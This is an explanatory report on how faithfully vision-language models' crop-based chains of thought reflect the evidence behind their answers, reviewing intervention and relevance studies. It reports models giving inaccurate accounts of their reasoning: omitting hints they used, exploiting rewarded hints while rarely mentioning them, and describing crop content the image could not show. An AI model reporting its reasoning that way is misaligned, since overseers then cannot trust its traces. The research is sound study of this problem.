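# Faithfulness of visual chains of thought to the evidence actually used

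## How models reason with crops and what faithfulness means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text as input and produces text. Its visual encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model takes these numbers and the words of the question and writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many such models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the older arrangement, the encoder processes the picture once and the reasoning after that is entirely in words. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, call this "thinking about images" and contrast it with "thinking with images", in which new pictures can enter as reasoning steps, making the chain of thought partly visual.

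The new picture is most often a crop, which is a region cut from the input image, usually enlarged, and returned to the model while it reasons. The model's trace consists of the text, the image operations and the returned images. It looks like an inspection record, with the place examined, the finding and the conclusion, so a person checking the answer would naturally want to rely on it. That is reasonable only if the inspected regions influenced the answer and the model described them truthfully, and the trace's appearance doesn't establish either.

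### One episode, step by step

A model might receive a photograph of a shopping street, 4,000 pixels wide, and the question "What word is on the small sign above the blue door?" The sign is about 80 pixels wide and reads LOCKS. An episode might run as follows.

1. The model receives the whole photograph and the question. The sign covers only a few patches, so the encoder may preserve little of its lettering.
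2. The model writes some text, for instance that the sign is hard to read at this size.
3. It writes a tool call, a request for an image operation, which here consists of the coordinates of a box around the sign.
4. A program outside the model cuts out that rectangle, enlarges it and returns it. This returned image is the observation. The encoder processes it, and the result joins the model's context, meaning everything that can influence the next token.
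5. The model writes more text: the crop shows a white board with the word LOCKS.
6. The model answers LOCKS, or requests another crop and goes round again.

*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially this loop. After each stretch of text, the model either answers or emits box coordinates, and every later token depends on all the text and images so far. An ordinary program makes the crop, so the picture in the trace is the region the model requested, and any falsehood has to be in the surrounding text. The full photograph stays in the context throughout, even after crops are added.

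### The models and the benchmarks

OpenAI's o3 made the approach popular in 2025. Earlier systems, according to *InSight-doc* (2026), relied on external detectors or scripted workflows and typically ran one fixed round of search. Experiments on faithfulness mostly use open models because, as *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out, outsiders can't alter o3's intermediate images.

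Five open models recur.

- DeepEyes learned to crop by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for correct answers that came after at least one crop.
- Pixel Reasoner, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixel Reasoner*, can zoom into images and select video frames, and its training rewards attempts at these operations.
- Mini-o3 searches for longer: Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, trained it with at most six turns, and in use it runs to tens of turns.
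- Thyme writes code that crops, zooms, rotates or adjusts contrast, and a sandbox runs the code and returns the result, as *Thyme* (2025) sets out.
- Qwen3-VL is a general-purpose family from Alibaba, which appears here mainly in its versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme all start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated systems.

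The standard test is V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about the attributes and relative positions of small objects in high-resolution photographs. HR-Bench is a similar test with larger images, in 4K and 8K versions of 800 questions each. The models differ widely in how often they crop. On V\*, Wang and colleagues counted about one tool call per question for DeepEyes, 0.9 for Pixel Reasoner, 1.1 for both Qwen3-VL models, 2.1 for Mini-o3 and 0.1 for Thyme. Tampering with Thyme's crops on V\* can therefore affect only a small share of its answers, so a null result there is weak evidence.

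### Three things that "faithful" can mean

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) apply to crops a definition that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg gave in 2020 for explanations in general. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. This is a sensible ideal, but nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, and for a trace with crops the ideal combines claims that need separate tests.

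The first claim, relevance, is that the crop contains the object or region the question asks about. The second, dependence, is that the answer changes when the content of the observation changes. The third, report accuracy, is that what the model writes about an observation matches what the observation shows. In the street photograph, any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, and all three can be false together.

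| Episode | Relevance | Dependence | Report accuracy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop shows the sign and the model transcribes it correctly, but it would have answered LOCKS whatever the crop showed | holds | fails | holds | right |
| The box lands on the shop next door; the model writes that the crop shows the word SOCKS, which it does, and answers SOCKS | fails | holds | holds | wrong |
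| The crop shows the sign; the model describes its black letters as gold, and a different word in the crop would have changed the answer | holds | holds | fails | right |
| The box lands on a brick wall; the model writes that the enlarged sign reads LOCKS, an answer it took from the photograph | fails | fails | fails | right |

Three of the four episodes end in the right answer, so a benchmark would score them the same. In the SOCKS episode, the crop influenced the answer but made it worse, so dependence on a crop does not guarantee a benefit. The utility of the crops, meaning whether correct observations make answers more accurate than they would be without them, is a separate question.

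Papers define these terms differently. Liu and colleagues count a crop as relevant if a second model, GPT-4o, judges that it supports the model's answer. The SOCKS crop is relevant by that standard because it supports the answer SOCKS, but it is irrelevant by the definition used here because it shows the wrong shop. They also measure sufficiency, which requires GPT-4o to answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and the SOCKS crop would fail that test.

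Su, Wang and colleagues saw something like the brick-wall episode early, when they had GPT-4o write example traces to train Pixel Reasoner. GPT-4o sometimes performed a mistaken visual operation, ignored the result and reached the correct answer by textual reasoning. The researchers called these traces "bypassing trajectories" and switched to a template to keep them out of the training set.

### Where the tests come from

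The methods for testing such traces come from work on text-only reasoning, where the same problem had appeared two years earlier. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts and found that models' explanations could omit the cue that had influenced them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with rows of dots, and recorded the effect on the answer.

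The results varied widely by task. On three sets of school-level science questions, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, but on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. How much the answers depended on the reasoning also did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet by the truncation measure the answers depended on it more than on any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the answer was already settled before the reasoning began. Such reasoning could still be faithful, they note, but there is no strong reason to expect it.

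Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used the planted-cue design again. The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, checked that the models had used them, and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a more worrying class of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. The unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, models were rewarded for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They exploited the hints on more than 99% of prompts but, in most test settings, mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, with rewards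 for correct results, raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

Both models are now old, and Anthropic conceded at the time that the set-up was contrived and the questions too easy to require written reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the field in general still relies on planted cues. An exception is *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, in which Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted none. They asked models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and looked for systematic Yes (or No) answers to both, each with a plausible argument. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. They also warn that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to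 the internal computation, a caution that applies equally to every behavioural test of crops.

Anyone can check the claim "the crop shows the word LOCKS" against the crop, whereas a sentence in a text-only chain of thought has no independent object to check it against. This comparison settles whether the report is accurate in that case, but showing that the answer depends on the crop still requires an experiment.

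### A causal graph for a crop

Wang and colleagues represent that experiment as a causal graph with five variables: the image I, the question Q, the tool call T, the observation O and the answer Y. The model produces T from I, Q and any earlier calls and observations. The cropping program produces O from I and T. The model then produces Y from all four. An arrow in the graph means that one variable helps determine another, and the arrows form three routes from the input to the answer.

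- On the direct path, (I, Q) → Y, the model gets the word from the whole photograph.
- On the route through the observation, T → O → Y, the call selects a region and the content of the crop informs the answer. This is how the trace presents matters.
- On the shortcut, T → Y, the act of calling shifts the answer whatever comes back. A request to zoom in on the sign might, for example, make the model more confident in a word it already favoured.

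An intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the trace, can separate these routes. Comparing episodes with and without crops is not enough, because a model may crop more often on hard questions, and cropping would then go together with wrong answers even if every crop helped. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(O = o′) means that the experimenter sets the observation O to o′ regardless of what the tool call requested. For example, the tool call might request a crop of the sign and return an equally large crop of pavement. The intervention cuts the arrows that lead into O and leaves those that lead out of it.

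One episode proves little, so researchers average over many. Score Y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The average treatment effect of replacing the real crop o with o′ is then

E[Y | do(O = o′)] − E[Y | do(O = o)],

where E stands for the average over all questions. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly with its real crops and 160 with substitutes. The effect is −5 percentage points.

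This number can understate how many answers depended on the crop. A net loss of ten correct answers may mean that ten went from right to wrong, or that 25 did while 15 went from wrong to right, in which case 40 answers depended on the crop. A change from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. An effect on accuracy near zero therefore does not show that no answer changed.

The result also depends on how the experimenter handles the rest of the trace. Liu and colleagues swap the crop but keep the model's original text. If that text includes "the crop shows the word LOCKS", the model can still read what the original crop showed, and its answer may survive the swap. They describe their analysis as a diagnostic probe and disclaim strict causal identification. Wang and colleagues avoid this leak in their test of whole traces by having the model write new text after each corrupted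 image. However, a model that notices something wrong may keep requesting crops until it reaches its limit without answering. This counts as an error, so the measured effect mixes lost evidence with failed attempts at repair. For single crops, they hold the call and the preceding text fixed and vary only the returned image, so the text's contribution cancels out. Their measure, Visual Evidence Gain, is based on this comparison.

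### The same evidence twice

Even a perfect intervention would leave a harder problem, because the crop is a piece of the photograph and the photograph stays in the context. Suppose the crop of the sign is blanked and the model still answers LOCKS. The model may have ignored the crop in the original run too. Or it may have used the crop in the original run and, once the crop was blanked, relied on the few patches of the photograph that contain the sign. The test gives the same result in both cases, even though the original trace was faithful in the second.

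Wang and colleagues print a trace in which Qwen3-VL-8B openly falls back on the original image. The model was asked what a glove was made of and received a black image in place of its crop. Its trace included an apology for a technical problem with the display, then returned to the original image, described a thin, bright blue glove and gave the answer "rubber". DeepEyes, given random noise on the same question, also answered "rubber". It had already favoured rubber before it zoomed in, and its trace afterwards described the glove's smooth, pliable texture as though the crop had confirmed this. Neither answer depended on the crop, but the traces differ in report accuracy, because Qwen3-VL-8B's mentioned the failed image while DeepEyes's described a texture that the noise could not have shown.

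The text experiments of 2023 contain the same ambiguity. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% on the easiest science questions both with and without a chain of thought. Cutting the reasoning short could hardly have changed many of those answers, however closely the model followed its reasoning. On AQuA, the model scored only 28% without reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suggest that it may have relied more on its reasoning because it could not do the task otherwise.

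This suggests two ways to make the test more informative for crops. The experimenter can weaken the direct path, by choosing targets too small to read in the full image or by degrading the full image itself. The experimenter can also replace the crop with a doctored one that contradicts the photograph, such as one in which the sign reads SOCKS instead of LOCKS. If the answer becomes SOCKS, the crop's content influences the answer even when the photograph contradicts it. If the answer stays LOCKS, the model followed the photograph when the two disagreed, but the crop may still influence the answer when they agree. The test is least informative when the experimenter blanks the crop of a sign that the model can easily read in the full image. An unchanged answer in that case needs to be compared with the model's accuracy on the same questions without crops.

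## Wrong crops and right answers in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner

Two research groups examined DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner in the autumn of 2025. Liu and colleagues altered the crops and recorded whether the answers changed, which tests dependence. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, checked whether any of the crops behind each correct answer showed the object in question, which tests relevance. Both sets of results reflect poorly on the models, but even together they don't show that the models crop only for appearance and guess the answer. How much they do show depends on what each group held fixed.

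### Spoiling the images and spoiling the text

Liu and colleagues use only traces that contain at least one crop, excluding questions that the model answered in words alone. They corrupt either the images or the words in the trace, have the model produce a new final answer, and compare its correctness with the original answer's.

To spoil the images, they replace each crop with another region of the same photograph, shifted and rescaled so that its intersection over union with the original is below 0.1. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. For example, if two square boxes are each 100 pixels wide and one is 85 pixels to the right of the other, they share 1,500 pixels and together cover 18,500, which gives 0.08 and meets the threshold. A much larger box that contains the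 whole original could also meet it, since a 400-by-400 box around a 100-by-100 one gives only 0.06. The test was also run with random noise, which avoids this problem because it shows no part of the photograph.

They corrupt the text by having a language model introduce exactly one mistake into the reasoning. The mistake must concern the subject of the question, and the false value must be one of the wrong answer options. For example, if the reasoning calls a scarf green and red is one of the wrong options, every "green" becomes "red", so the text stays consistent but supports a wrong answer.

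The Visual Effect is the change in accuracy after the images are spoiled, and the Textual Effect is the change after the words are spoiled. Each comes to the same simple sum:

effect = (answers that went from wrong to right − answers that went from right to wrong) / all answers.

Since the model answers the same questions twice, the significance test should compare the paired answers. Liu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores questions whose correctness didn't change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with its own crops, and the swap makes eight right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, an effect of −6 percentage points. If the swap made no systematic difference, the directions of those ten changes would be like ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to two would then be 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 0.11, which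 is above the customary significance threshold of 0.05.

If six right answers had become wrong and none had gone the other way, the effect would again be −6 points, but the p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03. This result counts as significant even though fewer answers changed than in the first case. Liu and colleagues tend to read a lower p-value as a sign of stronger causal influence. That reading needs care because McNemar's test detects a lopsided change and is a poor measure of how many answers depended on the crop.

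The table gives their results when random noise replaces the crops. This was the visual test in the first version of the paper. The November 2026 revision makes shifted crops the main test and keeps noise as a robustness check.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy with original trace (%) | Visual Effect (points) | p | Textual Effect (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | 89.00 | −0.52 | 1.0000 | −13.09 | 0.0001 |
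| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 76.25 | −0.63 | 0.3323 | −13.25 | <0.0001 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 70.75 | +0.50 | 0.5235 | −9.00 | <0.0001 |
| Pixel Reasoner | V\* | 87.43 | +0.55 | 1.0000 | −8.20 | 0.0001 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 76.06 | +0.14 | 1.0000 | −4.51 | <0.0001 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 73.72 | −0.69 | 0.4583 | −3.16 | 0.0038 |

Replacing every crop with noise changed accuracy by less than one point in all six rows, and raised it in three. On V\*, the net change for each model was one question. One false statement in the text lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. With shifted crops, the magnitudes differ, but Liu and colleagues report the same overall pattern.

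Only one visual result is significant at the 0.05 level when the benchmarks are split by question type. Pixel Reasoner lost 2.04 points on single-object questions in HR-Bench 8K (p = 0.0386). Two models, three benchmarks and two question types make twelve such tests, so one result at that level is not surprising even if the noise had no effect.

Noise changed the correctness of few answers in either direction, so the near-zero net effect does not hide large opposing changes. If the test took its exact coin-toss form, only one split of the changed answers fits each printed p-value, given the number of questions and a net change of more than one. By this calculation, eleven of DeepEyes's right answers on HR-Bench 4K became wrong and six wrong answers became right. On the 8K version, the counts are nine and thirteen. The totals are 17 and 22 out of 800 answers, under 3% in both cases.

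On V\*, the false statement made 15 of Pixel Reasoner's 160 right answers wrong, and 33 of DeepEyes's 170. The other 145 and 137 stayed right, although the reasoning given to the model now consistently supported a wrong option. The text clearly had more influence than the crops, but for most questions neither determined the answer, and the full photograph is the obvious candidate for what did.

The comparison between text and crops is also uneven, because the altered text contains a planted falsehood, while noise contains no information and a shifted crop usually shows something irrelevant. A model with a second source of evidence can do without a missing crop and still be misled by a false one. A fair comparison with the sentence about a red scarf would use a doctored crop.

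In another check, Liu and colleagues masked only the target in the crop, using the boxes that V\* provides for relevant objects. DeepEyes lost 0.52 points (p = 1.0000) and Pixel Reasoner lost 1.09 (p = 0.6250). However, when a crop missed the target, they masked a random patch of the crop, and we should not expect hiding part of an irrelevant crop to matter. The second study measures how often crops missed the target, which affects how to read the first.

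### Which text survives the swap

How strongly these numbers support the conclusion that the models ignored their crops depends on how much of the original text was kept. According to the caption of a worked example in the appendix, the answer comes after the chain of thought, with or without an intervention. This would mean that all of the model's reasoning is kept, including anything it wrote after seeing the real crop, and only the final answer is new. Elsewhere, the appendix describes the interventions as happening "during the generation process", which is less clear and might mean that some later text was rewritten. The equations and the caption favour the reading that only the answer is new.

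The test therefore misses any influence the crop has on the answer through those sentences, which would count toward the crop's total effect. The large Textual Effect is consistent with such influence, since the crop's content would have reached the answer through the text.

Liu and colleagues disclaim causal identification, but in their abstract they interpret the result to mean that "the visual evidence is largely ignored". The probe alone doesn't establish this, because a model that transcribes its crops and then relies on the transcript could produce the same numbers.

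In an appendix, Hou and colleagues supply most of what is missing. On V\*, they tampered with every crop as it came back and let the model continue, so that later text, tool calls and the answer could all change. They tried masking the crop, replacing it with noise, replacing it with a random non-overlapping region, and removing it. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each part of the trace changed.

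| Model | What changed | Masked | Noise | Other region | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | Reasoning text | 39.7 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 16.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Later tool calls | 18.3 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Answer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| DeepEyes | Reasoning text | 5.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepEyes | Later tool calls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepEyes | Answer | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

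The answers rarely changed even though the model was free to write something new. For these two models on V\*, then, the retained text was not hiding a large total effect. The figures count any change of answer, including from one wrong option to another, so if anything they overstate the crops' effect. The table has no row for a rerun with the real crops, and some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. There is no matching test on HR-Bench, where the targets are harder to see and a leak through the text could matter more.

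The two models reached their stable answers differently. Pixel Reasoner's reasoning changed on more than a quarter of the questions when the crop was masked, replaced by noise or taken from elsewhere, and with masks or noise its later tool calls changed on about one question in six. It detected that something was different but usually gave the same answer. Hou and colleagues describe both models as largely insensitive to the tampering, which is fair for the answers but understates how much Pixel Reasoner's reasoning and tool calls changed.

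DeepEyes barely reacted to noise. Its reasoning text changed on only 2.6% of questions, and its later tool calls never changed. Its answer changed on 5.8% of questions, so on at least 3%, the answer changed while the reasoning stayed the same. This was only about six questions, but the noise affected those answers in a way nobody could detect by reading the trace.

### Whether the crops show the object

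To test relevance, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o each crop with the question and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object or content mentioned in the question. They counted a trace as faithful if at least one of its crops passed. On V\*, 57% of DeepEyes's right answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's had traces that met this standard. They measured only relevance, as this report uses the term. According to the slides for their conference talk on the same audit, the judge checks only tool outputs, and the audit does not evaluate the reasoning text.

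The full results also cover HR-Bench and give each figure as a share of all questions, whether answered correctly or not. The table's fifth column is the difference between the third and fourth, and the last column gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of both systems, without any crops.

| Model | Benchmark | Right answer (%) | Right, and a crop shows the object (%) | Right, and no crop shows it (%) | Base model right without crops (%) |
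|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | 84.8 | 49.7 | 35.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 73.1 | 24.7 | 48.4 | 68.6 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 69.1 | 6.7 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | V\* | 79.6 | 34.1 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 70.1 | 20.1 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Pixel Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 68.5 | 7.6 | 60.9 | 63.6 |

Relevance falls steeply as the images get larger, while accuracy falls much less. On the 8K images, only about one in ten of either model's right answers came with a crop that showed the object. Thyme scored far lower, at 7.0% on V\* and about 1% on both versions of HR-Bench, mainly because it seldom crops.

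Liu and colleagues use a stricter relevance prompt, which tells GPT-4o to reject the crops if any claim in the model's answer lacks visible support. In their sufficiency test, GPT-4o answers using only the crops and their coordinates, and it may say that it doesn't know. Each cell below gives the percentages for relevance and sufficiency, in that order.

| Model | V\*, one object | V\*, relations between objects | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
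|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 75.7 / 85.4 | 10.5 / 19.4 | 38.1 / 44.1 | 24.5 / 25.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 35.1 / 45.0 | 12.5 / 34.7 | 32.4 / 41.6 | 21.9 / 34.0 |

Much of the apparent failure on V\* comes from questions about spatial relations between objects. A tight crop of a dog cannot show whether it is to the left or right of a bicycle, even if the dog was a sensible place to look. DeepEyes's crops supported its answer on three quarters of the questions about one object but only a tenth of those about relations. Its crops are also small, covering 0.7% of the photograph on average on V\*, against 9.9% for Pixel Reasoner. Liu and colleagues suggest that such small crops often hold too little information, especially when a question involves several objects or a large one. Pixel Reasoner's larger crops include much that is irrelevant to the question.

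Over all of V\*, the relevance scores are 50% for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel Reasoner, somewhat below the 57% and 43% in the other audit. A stricter prompt would explain those lower scores, but not the results on HR-Bench 8K, where the scores are 24% and 22% with the strict prompt and only about 10% and 11% of right answers with the lenient one. Part of this reversal may be because Liu and colleagues include wrong answers and count a crop that supports one as relevant. The two groups also ran the models under somewhat different conditions, since DeepEyes scored 89.0% on V\* for one and 84.8% for the other. Still, the same judge model gives figures that differ by a factor of two under two reasonable prompts, so neither figure is precise enough to quote to the nearest percentage point.

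There are also signs of inconsistency within a single study. For Pixel Reasoner's 72 relational questions on V\*, the percentages correspond to 25 questions whose crops sufficed for the right answer and nine whose crops supported the model's answer. Pixel Reasoner got 12 of the 72 wrong, which can explain at most 12 of the 16 extra cases. In at least four cases, then, GPT-4o reached the right answer from the crops but also judged that they did not support that answer. GPT-4o may have inferred the relation from the coordinates, or picked an option when it should have declined.

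Liu and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators, which properly tests whether GPT-4o applies a rubric as a person would, but not whether the rubric is good. The lenient prompt passes a crop that shows any one of the things mentioned, so a crop of nearly the whole photograph should pass almost automatically. Hou and colleagues print a similar trace from their own model. Asked where a person stands in relation to a recycling bin, the model first crops too tightly and then requests a box that covers 73% of the image. According to the trace, both the person and the bin are now visible. If so, the printed prompt ought to pass it, yet Hou and colleagues list the trace among their unfaithful examples, presumably because a crop that large doesn't locate anything.

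GPT-4o will also sometimes err in the other direction, failing to recognise a small or awkwardly cut object that is in the crop. Crops make its task easier, but from the full images it answered only 64.4% of V\* questions correctly, fewer than either of the models whose crops it was judging. Both groups relied on GPT-4o, so their findings that many crops miss the target are not fully independent.

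### What a miss or a hit says about the answer

A crop that shows the target may not have affected the answer, which is why Hou and colleagues ran the tampering experiment. On V\*, DeepEyes gave a right answer with a relevant crop on about 95 of the 191 questions. In that experiment, noise changed its answer on about eleven questions in all. Even if all eleven had a relevant crop, and assuming the tampering started from comparable episodes, at least 84 of the 95 answers would have been the same without the crop. For Pixel Reasoner, the corresponding figures are about 61 out of 65.

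This calculation also addresses an objection to the interventions. If half of a model's crops miss the target, replacing those crops swaps one irrelevant picture for another, so the average effect will be small however much the model uses the good crops. This is true, but it doesn't fully explain the small effect on V\*. Even if all of DeepEyes's changed answers came from the half with relevant crops, only about 12% of the answers in that half would have changed, compared with 6% overall. The other 88% may have stayed the same because the crop repeats information already in the photograph, and no test of this kind can rule that out.

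An irrelevant crop doesn't show that the answer was a guess, because the full photograph was in the context throughout. In Hou and colleagues' results, the base model gets 75.0% of V\* right without any crops. The examples they print have four options, on which blind guessing would yield 25%. On HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyes gave a right answer without a relevant crop on 62.4% of questions, and the base model was right on 63.6%. Hou and colleagues suggest that the models can often guess from cues in the text, such as the answer options. That may happen sometimes, but reading the photograph is enough to explain this many right answers.

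A result from their training experiments supports the same conclusion. When they trained the base model by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of tool use, it soon reverted to reasoning in text and rarely used its tools. It still scored 78.5% on V\*, 73.0% on HR-Bench 4K and 69.9% on HR-Bench 8K. The two HR-Bench scores are within about a point of those of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, with hardly any crops. On V\* it is about six points behind DeepEyes. The crops may have helped DeepEyes there, but the training data also differed and could account for the gap.

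A crop that misses the target can even be useful in a search that takes several steps. If the crop shows only empty pavement, the model can rule out that area and may choose a better crop next. Hou and colleagues count a trace as faithful if any crop hits the target, which excuses such misses when a later crop succeeds. But their criterion does not count a trace as faithful when the model uses a crop to rule out one place and then finds the object in the full image.

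Relevance is therefore a weak guide to whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues plotted their relevance and sufficiency scores against accuracy for each combination of model and question type, including several model variants they had trained themselves. Higher relevance sometimes went with higher accuracy and sometimes didn't, and the pattern for sufficiency was even less regular. They argue that the scores are still useful because in fields such as medical imaging, someone may need to audit the evidence behind a correct answer.

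Both groups blame the training reward, which credited the final answer and the act of cropping regardless of what the crop showed, and both propose a reward for better crops. The existing models they studied have about seven billion parameters and share a base model. Liu and colleagues expect larger models to have the same fault, citing earlier work on unfaithful reasoning, but they leave testing this to future work.

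## Deleting the intermediate images

Blanking or swapping a crop still puts an image into the model's context. A blunter test lets the model reason and request crops as usual but returns no image. The resulting change in accuracy measures how much the crops help, but not whether they are relevant or whether the model's reports are accurate.

Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026) ran this test on DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme in *Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that current vision-language models seldom think with interleaved images, meaning images that arrive between stretches of reasoning text. The scores below are reprinted from Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Thinking Once Is Enough*, which had itself reprinted them. Each pair gives the score with the returned images and then without them.

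| Benchmark | Base model | DeepEyes | Pixel Reasoner | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 76.4 | 84.3 / 84.3 | 85.3 / 83.8 | 83.8 / 83.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.1 | 72.8 / 72.3 | 72.5 / 72.5 | 78.3 / 78.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 65.5 | 69.3 / 69.5 | 68.9 / 67.9 | 72.3 / 72.4 |
| MME-Real-Lite (real-world scenes) | 44.5 | 53.9 / 53.5 | 50.0 / 49.3 | 53.8 / 53.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.1 | 86.1 / 86.1 | 87.1 / 87.1 | 87.7 / 87.7 |
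| OCRBench (reading text) | 88.2 | 85.3 / 85.0 | 82.1 / 82.5 | 86.7 / 86.8 |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 46.1 | 44.7 / 43.4 | 42.1 / 41.6 | 50.6 / 50.3 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 26.6 | 26.0 / 26.6 | 27.6 / 27.3 | 25.7 / 25.7 |

Deleting the images lowered 11 of the 24 scores, raised seven and left six unchanged. The largest loss, 1.5 points for Pixel Reasoner on V\*, amounts to three questions out of 191.

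The first four rows matter most because the trained models clearly beat the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on those benchmarks. Summed over the four, DeepEyes leads the base model by 25.8 points with its images and 25.1 without them. Thyme leads by 33.7 with its images and 33.5 without them. Pixel Reasoner's lead shrinks more, from 22.2 to 19.0, so its images may account for about a seventh of its gain. On the other four benchmarks, the trained models often do no better than the base model, so there is little gain to attribute to the images.

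### What the training improved

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to an improved "language generation distribution", meaning that fine-tuning shifts the model's next-token probabilities towards reasoning that ends in correct answers. The table supports this explanation to the extent that each trained model keeps most of its lead over the base model when the intermediate images are deleted.

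Training without crops gives similar results, with one exception. Mao and colleagues also reprint an ablation from the DeepEyes paper, in which reinforcement learning on text-only reasoning raised V\* accuracy from 71.2% to 88.5%, compared with 90.1% for the full system. The text-only version matched the full system on HR-Bench 4K, but on HR-Bench 8K it scored 60.8%, below the base model's 65.3% and almost 12 points below the full system. Crops may matter more in the largest images, but their absence can't fully explain the low score, because Hou and colleagues trained a model that had largely stopped using its tools and still scored 69.9% on the same benchmark.

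*Do Interleaved Images Really Help Thinking‑with‑Images Models?*, a post credited to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, makes the same argument about the same three models. It reports that a model trained on DeepEyes's data using text alone matched the full system. It also shows attention maps in which attention is concentrated on the original photograph and the model often seems to have its answer before it receives the crop. The maps cover only a few illustrative cases and are weaker evidence than the training result.

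More than the model's language may have improved. The part of the model that writes text also reads the visual tokens, so training it could make it better at picking small details out of the full photograph. Neither deleting the images nor training on text alone can distinguish this from better reasoning in words. Mao and colleagues' own method suggests that the first encoding of the photograph holds a good deal of information that the base model doesn't use. Halfway through the network, it keeps the visual tokens most relevant to the question and summarises the rest. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\* by 9.9 points, to 89.0%, with no crops and no further training.

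### Accuracy with and without the tool during training

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tracked the source of the gain during training. They used an outcome-only reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not previously been trained with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. At regular intervals they tested each model twice on V\*, the two HR-Bench sets and the three levels of VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark. In one run the model could crop, and in the other it had no tool and its prompt didn't mention one.

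Write A_with(t) and A_without(t) for the two accuracies at training step t. The tool's advantage is the gap between them:

G(t) = A_with(t) − A_without(t).

The improvement in accuracy with the tool then splits exactly into two parts:

A_with(t) − A_with(0) = [A_without(t) − A_without(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)].

Ma and colleagues call the first bracket intrinsic change and the second tool-induced change. These are the averages over the six benchmarks, in percent:

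| Model | Without tool, before → after | With tool, before → after | Tool's advantage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.36 → 63.36 | 41.93 → 65.35 | −6.43 → +1.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.99 → 69.31 | 61.24 → 74.23 | +8.25 → +4.92 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 23.42 points with the tool and 15.00 points without it. The 8.42-point difference, about a third of the improvement, is tool-induced, but most of it comes from removing a handicap. Offering the tool lowered accuracy by 6.43 points before training and raised it by 1.99 points afterward. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 12.99 points with the tool and 16.32 points without it, so the tool's advantage shrank by 3.33 points.

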